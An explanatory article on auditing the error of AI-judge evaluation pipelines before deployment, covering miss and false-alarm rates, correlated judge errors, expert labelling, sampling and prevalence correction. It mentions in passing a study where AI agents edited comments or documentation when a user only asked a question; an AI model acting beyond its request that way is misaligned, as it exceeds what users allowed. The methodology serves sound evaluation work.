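# Auditing the error of an automated AI evaluation pipeline before high-stakes deployment

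## What an evaluation pipeline is and what its error budget counts

An evaluation pipeline is the series of steps an organisation uses to test and score an AI system. Someone writes test prompts, the system answers them, a grader marks each answer, and the marks add up to a score. A person then uses that score to decide whether to release the system, buy it or leave it running. People can grade a few hundred answers by hand, but grading tens of thousands that way is slow and expensive, so testers increasingly use other AI models as graders, mostly large language models like those behind chatbots.

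Those models sometimes grade wrongly. An error audit measures how often and in which direction they err before anyone uses the results to make a high-stakes decision. It then compares the measured error with the error budget, which is the most error acceptable for that decision.

### The stages of a pipeline

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a working pipeline stage by stage. AILuminate is a safety benchmark, a fixed test for comparing systems, from the non-profit MLCommons. Version 1.0 began with 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and medical or legal advice without a disclaimer. Some prompts imitated a naive user who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitated a user who knows a little about AI safety and puts the request in a misleading context. None imitated an expert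 attacker, so a good grade is no evidence of how well a system would resist one.

Software sends each prompt to the system under test and stores the answer. This stage adds some error because language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different answer on another run.

The prompt and the answer then go to the judges, which in version 1.0 were several language models. MLCommons had fine-tuned some of them on answers labelled by people, and gave written instructions to others, which were general-purpose models. Each judge classified the answer as violating the safety policy or not. MLCommons used several judges because a single one might be biased towards systems from its own developer. It kept their identities secret so that nobody could use the same judges to filter a system's answers and get a perfect score.

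A pipeline can also contain components that act as judges but aren't called judges. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) gives as examples the safety filter that blocks certain outputs, the component that ranks documents for a model to read, and the router that chooses which model receives a query. These components score or sort content, and they can be wrong. None of the 49 studies in the review had identified or audited such a component. An auditor who relies on the developer's list of judges may therefore miss some.

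If a pipeline has several judges, it may combine their verdicts by majority vote or flag an answer as soon as any one judge does. Some pipelines instead run the judges in sequence, with each checking a different aspect or working on the previous one's output. MLCommons did not publish the rule for its ensemble of judges, but chose it mainly to limit the number of unsafe answers marked as safe. As a result, the ensemble marked a high proportion of acceptable answers as unsafe. From version 1.2, MLCommons replaced the ensemble with a single evaluator it had trained itself, so the ensemble's error rates do not apply to later versions.

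Human reviewers then check the answers, usually a sample. If they see only the flagged answers, they can clear false alarms, but they will never find an unsafe answer that the judges passed.

The pipeline's results inform the release decision. AILuminate summarizes its results as one of five grades, intended for non-technical people deciding whether to release or buy a system. The top grade requires that no more than 0.1% of answers violate the policy, or 12 in 12,000. If the judges wrongly flagged one answer in a thousand, a perfectly safe system would reach that limit through their errors alone. The other four grades depend on how the system compares with a reference system graded by the same judges. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this offsets much of the over-flagging, which is right as long as the judges over-flag both systems to a similar degree. They name three main sources of uncertainty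 in the score (the choice of prompts, the randomness of the answers and the judges' errors) and found the judges' errors to be the largest. The resulting uncertainty could span more than one grade.

### Judges, expert labels and two kinds of error

A judge is any automated grader that gives a verdict on an output. Many judges work from a rubric, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines in *Best Practice* (2026) as a set of scoring levels, with explicit criteria for each, that domain experts help develop.

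To find out how often a judge is wrong, an auditor needs something to compare it with. That is the expert label, the verdict of a qualified person on the same answer. Suppose that experts have labelled 500 answers and found 100 of them unsafe, and that a judge has graded all 500:

| | Expert label: unsafe | Expert label: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the answer | 90 (caught) | 20 (false alarms) |
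| Judge passes the answer | 10 (misses) | 380 (rightly passed) |

A miss is an unsafe answer that the judge passes. The miss rate is the share of unsafe answers that are misses, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. A false alarm is an acceptable answer that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate here is 20 out of 400 acceptable answers, or 5%. The medical literature on diagnostic tests reports the same information as sensitivity (one minus the miss rate) and specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate). The two rates need to be treated separately because a miss can hurt a user, while a false alarm mostly wastes a reviewer's time or holds back a useful answer.

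Prevalence is the true share of unsafe answers among the answers a judge grades. It is 20% in the table but may be far lower in live use, because auditors often collect unsafe answers on purpose to have enough to count.

With more than one judge, a further quantity comes in. Two judges that each miss 10% of unsafe answers may miss different answers, in which case each covers for the other, or they may miss the same ones, in which case the additional judge adds nothing. Error correlation measures where a pair of judges lies between these cases. Its usual form for yes-or-no outcomes is the phi coefficient. If $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the miss rates of judges A and B, and $m_{AB}$ is the share of unsafe answers that both of them miss, then

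$$\phi=\frac{m_{AB}-m_A\,m_B}{\sqrt{m_A(1-m_A)\,m_B(1-m_B)}}$$

The product $m_A m_B$ is the share of unacceptable answers that both judges would miss if their misses were independent. Phi is zero when the actual share equals this product, and one when the two judges miss exactly the same answers. Applying the same formula to acceptable answers gives the correlation between their false alarms.

### The error budget and its model in metrology

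System error is the miss rate and false-alarm rate of the final verdict that the pipeline's combining rule produces. The error budget is the largest system error acceptable for the decision, divided among the sources of error in the pipeline. If the judges' errors use up most of the budget, little remains for errors from unrepresentative prompts or mistaken expert labels.

The closest model for this is the uncertainty budget of metrology, the science of measurement. A laboratory that calibrates a weight or a resistor has to state how far its result could be off, and in 1980 an international working group recommended a common way of doing so. The recommendation grew into the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, or JCGM (2023), publishes the Guide in several parts, of which JCGM 100 sets out the law of propagation of uncertainty.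 In its vocabulary of measurement terms JCGM defines an uncertainty budget as a statement of a measurement's uncertainty, of the components of that uncertainty and of how they combine. A note adds that the budget should include covariances, and the propagation formula makes plain why:

$$u_c^2(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i^2\,u^2(x_i)+2\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\sum_{j=i+1}^{N}c_i\,c_j\,u(x_i)\,u(x_j)\,r(x_i,x_j)$$

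Here $y$ is the final result, $u_c(y)$ is its combined uncertainty, and $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the inputs. The uncertainty $u(x_i)$ of each input is a standard deviation. The coefficient $c_i$ is the amount $y$ changes when $x_i$ increases by one unit, and $r(x_i,x_j)$ is the correlation between two inputs. The single sum adds up what the inputs would contribute if they were uncorrelated. The double sum is the covariance term, which is zero when the inputs are uncorrelated. When inputs that move $y$ in the same direction also tend to have errors of the same sign, the covariance term is positive, and the combined uncertainty is larger than it would be if the inputs were uncorrelated.

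Leaving out the covariance term can make the estimated uncertainty much too small. Suppose a technician calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard resistor, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm, and wires them in series to make 10,000 ohms. Any error in the standard shifts all ten values by the same amount in the same direction, so the uncertainty of the total is ten times 0.1, or 1 ohm. Without the covariance term, the calculation would give 0.32 ohm. Judges trained on much the same text can likewise share errors, and *JuryProbe* (2026) cites a finding by Kohli that a large panel of judges can amount to far fewer independent votes.

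The formula has to be adapted for judges because it combines standard deviations and relies on a linear approximation, while a judge's verdict is a yes or a no and a majority vote is not linear. An auditor therefore works with the probability that particular judges miss the same answer. Covariance still enters through phi, whose numerator is the covariance of the two judges' misses.

An error budget also differs in purpose from a metrologist's uncertainty budget, which describes how uncertain a result is but sets no limit on that uncertainty. A separate part of the Guide, on conformity assessment, covers whether a measured item meets a requirement. An error audit should include both the description of the error and the limit on it.

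### Scatter that shrinks and error that stays

More data reduces the random errors in the budget but not the systematic ones. Random error varies from one repetition to the next and averages out, so using four times as many independent test answers roughly halves the scatter in the average. Systematic error shifts every repetition in the same direction. If a judge always passes a drug dose given in the wrong unit, it will do so whether the sample has a hundred answers or a million.

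A tester who treats all error as random scatter becomes more confident with each new item, but may be growing more confident in a wrong number. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, demonstrates this on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Three judges scored each match under five wordings of their instructions. Messing then simulated a tester who uses one judge and one wording and reports the ordinary 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the target value 95 times in 100. The interval performed reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 it contained the target only 78% of the time, because the extra matches had narrowed it around the answer peculiar to that judge and wording.

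The target in this simulation was the average over all fifteen combinations of judge and wording, not the human votes. The result therefore shows how much the choice of judge matters, but not whether any judge is right. Messing says explicitly that correctness is a separate matter and that assessing it requires labels from outside the pipeline.

In the same analysis of 141 answers to AILuminate prompts, differences among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and the wording of their instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Averaging over more judges reduces the variance that comes from differences among them, but it does not reduce an error that all the judges share. A shared error causes no disagreement, so the variance does not include it.

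A systematic error is much less of a problem once someone has measured it. Metrologists correct a result for known effects and enter only the uncertainty of the correction in the error budget. An auditor who knows a judge's miss rate can correct the judge's count of unsafe answers in a similar way.

### A running example

Suppose a medical-advice assistant gives 100,000 answers a month, of which 2,000 (2%) are unsafe. Three judges grade every answer. Each misses 10% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The people who decide on deployment will tolerate a system miss rate of 5%, or 100 unsafe answers a month that get past the judges.

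No judge meets that limit alone. Whether the three meet it together depends on how their verdicts are combined and how often they miss the same answers, neither of which can be determined from these numbers.

### The audit in four steps

The auditor first measures each judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate on an audit set of expert-labelled answers that nobody has used to build or tune the judges. The auditor then uses the labelled answers graded by two or more judges to estimate how often the judges err on the same answers. Next, the auditor calculates the system error from these figures and the rule for combining the judges' grades, and compares it with the error budget. Finally, the auditor records in writing the residual risk, which is the expected harm and the worst plausible harm that remain when the pipeline and any other safeguards work as measured.

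No standards body appears to have published this whole procedure under one name. The US standards institute, NIST, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance, that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". The call closed in March 2026.

The closest thing to a single named procedure is the "error propagation audit", proposed for healthcare in the MedJUDGE framework of *A Scoping Review*. Its five steps cover held-out expert labels, correlations from overlapping subsets, a computed system error, a documented error budget, and cases in which all the judges fail at once, such as rare diseases. The framework limits system error to 5% for uses with high clinical risk. *A Scoping Review* describes the framework's thresholds as preliminary, and none of the 49 studies it covers had quantified how the errors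 of several judges compound.

MedJUDGE also gives each judge a single error rate that combines misses and false alarms, whereas the four-step audit keeps them separate. The rest of the audit uses established methods. Medicine has long tested diagnostic methods against a reference standard, and metrology has a rule that errors with a common cause must not be added as if they were independent.

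## Expert labels as the standard of comparison

Mistakes in the expert labels distort a judge's measured error rates. If an expert wrongly labels an acceptable answer unsafe and the judge correctly passes it, the audit wrongly counts that pass as a miss.

A label can serve as the standard if a qualified person assigned it using a written rubric, without seeing the judge's verdict, and if nobody had used the labelled answer to tune the judge. The auditor also needs a rule for answers on which experts disagree, written before labelling starts so that nobody can choose the rule that makes the judge look most accurate.

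### What makes a label fit to use

The labeller has to be better at the task than the AI judge being audited. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared language models' grades with experts' grades on tasks such as essays and biology questions. In several cases, the best model grader matched the experts at least as closely as non-experts did, though the comparison with non-experts was a small pilot. If a non-expert and such a grader disagree, an auditor has no good reason to side with the non-expert.

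Auditors can also test the labellers by hiding items with known answers among the rest. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026), three people checked 72 arguments that a judge had accepted as sound, with eight known fallacies mixed in. They caught seven, seven and six of the eight. Eight items are too few to estimate an error rate precisely, but even careful people clearly miss some fallacies.

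A rubric matters most for borderline cases. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes a check of a judge that assesses how AI agents behave when a user only asks a question. A human labeller agreed with the judge on seven of ten runs. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments or documentation while answering, and the rubric didn't specify whether such edits counted. One more sentence in the rubric could have settled all three disagreements. The check exposed this gap even though ten runs are too few to estimate an error rate precisely, as the paper acknowledges.

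Labellers who see the judge's verdict tend to adopt it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers label quotations from community conversations by theme, with five people on each quotation. They scored GPT-4's labels by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Shared suggestions also make labellers agree more with each other, so high agreement among labellers who all saw the same verdict does not show that their labels are accurate. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether domain experts would resist this influence better than crowdworkers.

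A smaller comparison in *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) suggests the same. People checked labels that an AI had given to the mistakes of data-analysis agents. They agreed with 81.5% of the labels when they judged the cases without seeing the AI's labels, and with 89.0% when they saw the label and its supporting evidence. The two samples contained different cases, so the gap may not come entirely from seeing the label. But the researchers deliberately included hard borderline cases in the second sample, which should have lowered agreement.

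Finally, the audit set has to stay separate from the items used to build the judge. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), which used a detector to find edits that suppress security alerts, notes that refining a detector on a collection of data gives no grounds for trusting it on that collection. Dev and colleagues let software rewrite a judge's instructions to improve its score, and the result often overfitted the validation data. Likewise, when an auditor finds a flaw and fixes the judge's prompt, the items that revealed the flaw can no longer measure the repaired judge's error, so the next audit needs new items.

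### Where experts disagree

If two experts disagree about an answer, the judge's label has to contradict one of them. Some of a judge's apparent error is therefore disagreement among experts, and an auditor can separate this from the judge's own error only by having at least two experts label the same answers independently.

The raw percentage of agreement is a poor guide when unsafe answers are rare. Suppose two experts label 1,000 answers and each calls 20 unsafe, but only 10 of these are the same answers. They agree on 980 answers, or 98%, although they share only half of their unsafe verdicts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

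$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.98-0.9608}{1-0.9608}\approx 0.49$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can look low just because one class dominates, so *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* reports a different coefficient. If an auditor publishes the full table of counts, readers can calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

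A judge's agreement with experts means little unless we also know how much the experts agree with each other. In *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026), three people labelled 1,000 responses to requests for help with research misconduct. Kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.852 to 0.894, and the two AI judges scored 0.857 and 0.868 against the human consensus. By this measure, the judges agreed with the people about as much as the people agreed with each other. The comparison slightly favours the judges, because a consensus contains less individual error than one person's labels.

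*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports a different result. Two people labelled 185 responses without knowing which model had produced them or what the judges had decided. On whether a response was unsafe, kappa between the two people was 0.963, but kappa between each judge and the final labels was only 0.780 and 0.755. The people found the question easy, so most of the shortfall is due to the judges' errors.

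With only one labeller, an audit can't separate the judge's errors from disagreement among people. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one person agreed with the automated labels on 72 of 105 responses. The labels matched on 67 of the 74 responses that the person classed as compliance, refusal or a request for clarification, but on only 5 of the 31 in the remaining categories. Those categories may be hard for the judge, or people may disagree on them too, and only a second labeller could have shown which.

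An overall figure can also hide a category like that. In *ATOD* (Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026), one of the researchers reviewed 2,880 judge decisions. Agreement was 94.0% overall but 81.6% on the most subjective question, whether an assistant's unprompted action had been useful.

Some audits give disagreement a separate label. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) uses the reference labels safe, unsafe and disputed, and its three experts compared their decisions only after the blind stage. Other audits let labellers answer "can't tell" and exclude those items from the calculation. This usually lowers a judge's measured error, because judges often get wrong the items that people cannot decide, so the auditor should report how many were dropped.

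### Sampling rare failures

Suppose an auditor wants 300 unsafe answers in the audit set. If 2% of answers are unsafe, as with the medical-advice assistant, a random sample would need about 300 / 0.02 = 15,000 answers, and the experts would spend nearly all their time reading acceptable ones. A small random sample may contain too few unsafe answers to estimate the miss rate reliably. The agreement figures in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* imply that only 15 of its 185 responses were unsafe. Each judge passed one of the 15, so the measured miss rate of 7% is based on a single missed response.

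Auditors therefore over-sample suspect answers, such as those a judge has flagged, and correct for the surplus of unsafe answers by weighting. An answer that had a one-in-ten chance of selection stands for ten answers, and one that was certain to be selected stands only for itself. If $\pi_i$ is the chance of selecting answer $i$, the estimated numbers of missed and caught unsafe answers are

$$\hat M=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{missed}}\frac{1}{\pi_i},\qquad \hat C=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{caught}}\frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

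and the estimated miss rate is $\hat M/(\hat M+\hat C)$. The sums run over the answers that experts labelled unsafe. Statisticians call these Horvitz–Thompson estimates. They require the auditor to know every $\pi_i$, which is easy if a random draw with recorded probabilities picked the answers and impossible if somebody picked the interesting ones by eye.

### Verification bias

Weighting fails if some answers had no chance of being selected. The most damaging case is an audit that labels only the answers the judge flagged. It includes none of the judge's misses, so the measured miss rate is zero whatever the true rate is. Auditors usually do this to limit cost. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels for 6,642 outputs, all flagged by an initial judge, because labelling the rest would have used up the budget on harmless ones.

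Medical statisticians call this problem partial verification bias. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, define it as the bias that arises when a clinician reviews the records of an unrepresentative subset of patients and the analyst treats that subset as representative. They study algorithms that search health records for patients with a given condition. To address this bias, they propose reviewing the records of every patient the algorithm flags and a random sample of the rest.

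Labelling only the responses that two judges disagree on has a similar flaw. In *Before You Continue* (2026), two judges agreed on 939 of 986 responses. A review of the other 47 would have found none of the errors that both judges made, so the paper notes that further labelling must include responses on which they agree.

Sampling the passed answers removes the bias but leaves a great deal of uncertainty. One judge of the medical-advice assistant flags 1,800 of the 2,000 unsafe answers and 4,900 acceptable ones. It passes the other 93,300, of which 200 are unsafe. A random sample of 1,000 passed answers would contain about two of these misses, and each would represent about 93 misses among all the passed answers. The true miss rate is 10%, but the estimate would be 4.9% if the sample contained one miss and 13.5% if it contained three. Even a sample with no misses would be compatible, at 95%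 confidence, with up to about 340 misses among the passed answers.

The auditor can do better by having experts label a larger share of the answers where misses are likely. Suppose a second judge flags 4,800 of the passed answers, and 140 of the 200 misses are among them. If experts label 500 of these and 500 of the other 88,500, they should find about 15 misses in the first group. They will probably find none in the second group, but any miss they did find there would count as 177 misses in the estimate. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) warns that small selection probabilities produce large weights, so one unlucky draw can swing the estimate.

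*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) limits the weights by giving every item a minimum chance of selection. Above that minimum, the chance is proportional to $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, where $m$ is the estimated probability that the item is a positive, so the most uncertain items are the most likely to go to a human. The first estimates of $m$ come from a small random pilot. Poor estimates make the result less precise but do not bias it, because the auditor still knows every selection probability.

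The gain over plain random sampling may be modest. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, random sampling had a variance only about 8% above the lowest achievable. Tang and colleagues found that a similar pilot-based scheme reduced error when misses clustered in groups that the risk score could identify, but helped little otherwise.

Some auditors have already labelled an uneven sample without recording how they chose it. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) describes how to correct for this by estimating each item's chance of selection from its recorded features and weighting the item by the inverse of that chance. The correction works only if nothing unrecorded influenced the selection, so an auditor who can still design the sample should not rely on it.

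### Reweighting the LongDS-Bench audit

LongDS-Bench tests whether AI agents can carry out long data analyses, and a language model judges whether each answer matches the reference answer. To check that judge, Xu and colleagues drew 225 answers it had called correct and 225 it had called incorrect. Three people each labelled 150 of these answers without seeing the judge's scores. Here a positive is a correct answer, so sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.

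| | Human label: correct | Human label: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 203 | 22 | 225 |
| Judge: incorrect | 9 | 216 | 225 |

Taken at face value, the sensitivity is 203 / (203 + 9) = 95.8% and the specificity is 216 / (216 + 22) = 90.8%. But the sample is half and half by design. Suppose that in the full set of answers the judge calls only 20% correct. Out of 1,000 answers it would call 200 correct and 800 incorrect, and applying the audit's error shares to each group gives

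$$200\times\tfrac{203}{225}=180.4\qquad 200\times\tfrac{22}{225}=19.6\qquad 800\times\tfrac{9}{225}=32\qquad 800\times\tfrac{216}{225}=768$$

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{180.4}{180.4+32}\approx 84.9\%\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{768}{768+19.6}\approx 97.5\%$$

The nine wrongly rejected answers count for much more in the weighted estimate, because they came from a group four times as large as the other. The judge rejects about 15% of correct answers, compared with 4% in the unweighted estimate.

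How much this matters depends on the true mix. The five agents in the benchmark averaged about 41%, and at that rate the sensitivity would be 94.0%, close to the unweighted figure. On questions that asked an agent to return to an earlier stage of its analysis, they averaged 22%, which is nearer to the example. The sample was also balanced by subject, so sports supplied a sixth of the audited answers although it accounts for only 3 of the benchmark's 68 tasks. A full reweighting would correct for that too, but the published table pools the subjects. The table's rows sum to 229 and 221, while the text gives 225 for each, but using the table's counts changes the percentages by about 0.2 points at most.

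A sample with equal numbers of responses that the judge called safe and unsafe can greatly understate the share of unsafe responses it misses. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two people labelled 100 responses that a judge had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. They disagreed with the judge on one of the first group and 13 of the second. The judge therefore agreed with them on 93% of the sample but missed 13 of the 112 responses they labelled unsafe, a miss rate of 12%. If the judge called 20% of all responses unsafe, reweighting the sample to match would raise the miss rate to 34%.

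### Whether expert labels are good enough

One objection is that expert labels are too scarce and too unreliable to serve as the truth. Sampling partly solves the scarcity problem, since experts need to label only hundreds or a few thousand answers instead of the whole output. For rare failures, though, even a thousand labels left the medical-advice judge's miss rate very uncertain.

Unreliable expert labels also do the most harm where failures are rare. Suppose an expert wrongly calls 1% of acceptable answers unsafe. In the sample of 1,000 answers that the medical-advice judge passed, this adds about ten false misses to the two real ones. The estimated miss rate would be about 38% when the true rate is 10%. Tang and colleagues assume that the clinician's review is always right, which an auditor of AI judges usually cannot assume.

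A second label catches many of these mistakes. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers who saw neither verdict relabelled all 84 responses on which the judge and the first human label had disagreed. Of 74 apparent misses, 16 turned out to be errors in the human label, as did 2 of 10 apparent false alarms. But the reviewers rechecked only the disagreements, so every correction was in the judge's favour, and mistakes shared by the judge and the first labeller went undetected. Relabelling a random share of the agreements as well would correct that.

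When two experts' labels conflict, a third expert can adjudicate after reading both experts' reasons. This works well for slips and misreadings, but less well for real differences of opinion, where it only replaces two opinions with one.

Experts can be consistent even when the audit has asked them the wrong question. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), judges checked answers against source documents for any error, but the label recorded only whether an answer had repeated one particular planted error. Of the 25 apparent false alarms that people reviewed, 22 were real errors of another kind, two were labelling mistakes and one was unclear.

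Where more than one standard is defensible, the auditor can report the error under each. In the earlier example of 500 answers, a judge missed 10 of 100 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 20 of 400 acceptable ones. Suppose two experts agreed on 480 of the 500 and split on the other 20, and an adjudicator called 10 of those 20 unsafe. Suppose also that the judge flagged 8 of the 20, including 6 that the adjudicator called unsafe.

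| Rule for the disputed answers | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe if either expert says so | 18/110 = 16.4% | 18/390 = 4.6% |
| The adjudicator decides | 10/100 = 10.0% | 20/400 = 5.0% |
| Unsafe only if both experts say so | 6/90 = 6.7% | 26/410 = 6.3% |

The experts disagreed on only 4% of the answers, yet the miss rate more than doubles between the most lenient rule and the strictest. The disagreement doesn't affect the decision if the judge meets its limit under the strictest rule. If it meets the limit only under the most lenient rule, the people responsible for deployment have to decide which answers to call unsafe.

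## Measuring the error of one judge

Once experts have labelled the audit set, the auditor can measure the judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate. Many published checks of AI judges report only how often the judge agrees with people, which can be very high even for a judge that misses almost everything it should catch.

### Why agreement is not enough

Percentage agreement blends the two error rates in proportions that depend on the prevalence. If $\theta$ is the prevalence of unsafe answers, $m$ the miss rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate, then

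$$\text{agreement}=1-\theta m-(1-\theta)a$$

Each judge of the medical-advice assistant misses 10% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable ones. When 2% of the answers are unsafe, each judge agrees with the experts on 94.9% of answers. A judge that missed 60% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 4% of the acceptable ones would also agree with them on 94.9%, and a judge that passed every answer would agree on 98%.

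Cohen's kappa also depends on the prevalence of unsafe answers. A judge with these same error rates has a kappa of 0.82 on the earlier table of 500 answers, a fifth of them unsafe, but only 0.40 on the assistant's live answers.

Two judges with the same kappa can also err in opposite directions. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) tested whether films, toys and local businesses recommended by language models appear in a catalogue, and compared several automatic checks with 201 human judgments. Two text-matching rules had kappas of 0.513 and 0.507. The reported precision and recall imply that the first rule accepted 35 of the 72 titles that were not in the catalogue and rejected 6 of the 129 that were. The second accepted only 3 of the 72 but rejected 49 of the 129. The first rule therefore overstated the share of real titles by 14 percentage points,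 while the second understated it by 23.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* how large such a bias can get. A judge that agrees with the experts on 95% of answers can overstate the share of unsafe answers by five percentage points, which is more than twice the true share in the running example.

### How precise the two rates are

A judge that misses 30 of 300 unsafe answers has a measured miss rate of 10%, but another 300 answers would give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates. For a measured rate $\hat m$ among $n$ unsafe answers it is

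$$\frac{\hat m+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat m(1-\hat m)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from 7.1% to 13.9%. The simpler textbook interval, $\hat m\pm z\sqrt{\hat m(1-\hat m)/n}$, is nearly as good in this case but fails when misses are very rare. With no misses at all its width is zero, as if 300 answers had proved the judge perfect.

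If a judge misses none of $n$ unsafe answers, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of roughly $3/n$ on its true miss rate $m$. The bound comes from setting the chance of seeing no misses, $(1-m)^n$, to 5% and solving for $m$. A judge with no misses in 300 unsafe answers could therefore still miss about 1% of them in general.

The auditor can use these intervals to work out how many labels an error budget requires. Suppose the whole interval must lie below 5%, the limit in the running example. With 300 unsafe answers, the judge can miss at most seven. If it missed nine, the measured rate would be only 3%, but the interval would reach 5.6%.

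The false-alarm rate needs its own interval, calculated from the acceptable answers. The judge in the 500-answer table wrongly flagged 20 of 400, or 5%, with an interval from 3.3% to 7.6%. A false alarm usually does less harm than a miss, but this interval is still far too wide for estimating how many answers are unsafe.

Each of these intervals assumes that every answer of the relevant kind, unsafe or acceptable, had the same chance of entering the audit set. If the chances were unequal, the auditor has to weight the answers as described earlier, and the intervals usually get wider.

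### Correcting the judged rate

The share of answers that a judge flags is usually a poor estimate of the share that are unsafe. The flagged share $f$ consists of the unsafe answers that the judge catches and the acceptable ones that it wrongly flags:

$$f=\theta(1-m)+(1-\theta)a$$

In the running example this is 0.018 + 0.049, or 6.7%, more than three times the true 2%. Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

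$$\hat\theta=\frac{f-a}{1-m-a}=\frac{0.067-0.05}{1-0.10-0.05}=\frac{0.017}{0.85}=0.02$$

The correction recovers the true 2% exactly, but only because the example supplies the exact error rates. If the auditor measures the false-alarm rate as 6% when it is really 5%, the estimate falls to about 0.8%. If the auditor measures it as 4%, the estimate rises to about 3.1%. With the 400 acceptable answers in the earlier table, the interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 3.3% to 7.6%, which corresponds to estimates from about 4% down to below zero. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within one point takes about 1,800 acceptable answers.

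Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, bring the correction to AI judges and give an approximate variance for it. With $N$ judged answers, and an audit set of $n_u$ unsafe and $n_a$ acceptable ones, it is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{N}+(1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{a(1-a)}{n_a}+\theta^2\,\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n_u}}{(1-m-a)^2}$$

The three terms in the numerator come one each from the judged answers, the measured false-alarm rate and the measured miss rate. If the audit set has 300 unsafe and 1,000 acceptable answers, the 95% interval around the corrected rate of 2% runs from about 0.4% to 3.6%. The false-alarm term accounts for 98% of the variance, so judging another million answers would hardly narrow the interval.

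Lee and colleagues also derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between the two classes. In the running example, it gives about ten acceptable answers for each unsafe one. The rule uses the flagged share in place of the prevalence, which is a bad approximation when most flags are false alarms. Minimising the variance directly gives about 36 to one. Both splits are good only for estimating the prevalence. An auditor also needs the miss rate, which can be estimated only from unsafe answers.

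In simulations with a judge that was right on 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected share of answers judged correct almost never did. Lee and colleagues also tried the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena, using a tenth of the votes to measure the judge's error and the rest to test the correction. The correction reduced the bias for all six models they studied, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too imprecise to separate models of similar quality.

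The correction also applies only to the total. An auditor can use it to estimate that the assistant gave about 2,000 unsafe answers this month, but not to identify them, and the 200 that the judge passed still reach users.

### When the correction becomes unstable

The denominator of the correction, $1-m-a$, is Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It equals the rate at which the judge flags unsafe answers minus the rate at which it flags acceptable ones. A perfect judge has a J of 1. When J is 0, the judge flags both kinds at the same rate, so the flagged share doesn't depend on the prevalence of unsafe answers and can't be used to estimate it.

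A small J magnifies every error in the numerator. If the measured flagged share is off by one point, the corrected estimate is off by 1.2 points when J is 0.85 and by ten points when J is 0.1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions. When Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B's biology answers, its J was only 0.09, and the 95% interval for J included zero. The corrected interval for Gemma's accuracy covered most of the range from 0% to 100%.

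Fiedler recommends reporting J and both error rates, each with its interval. When J is low, he recommends weakening the conclusion instead of choosing the method that gives the most favourable result. He also measures how much J differs between the systems under test, because error rates measured on one system can be badly misleading when applied to another.

A high J does not guarantee a useful estimate, however. The judge in the running example has a J of 0.85, but its corrected estimate is unreliable because unsafe answers are rarer than false alarms. This makes the flagged share close to the false-alarm rate, and the estimate depends on the small difference between them.

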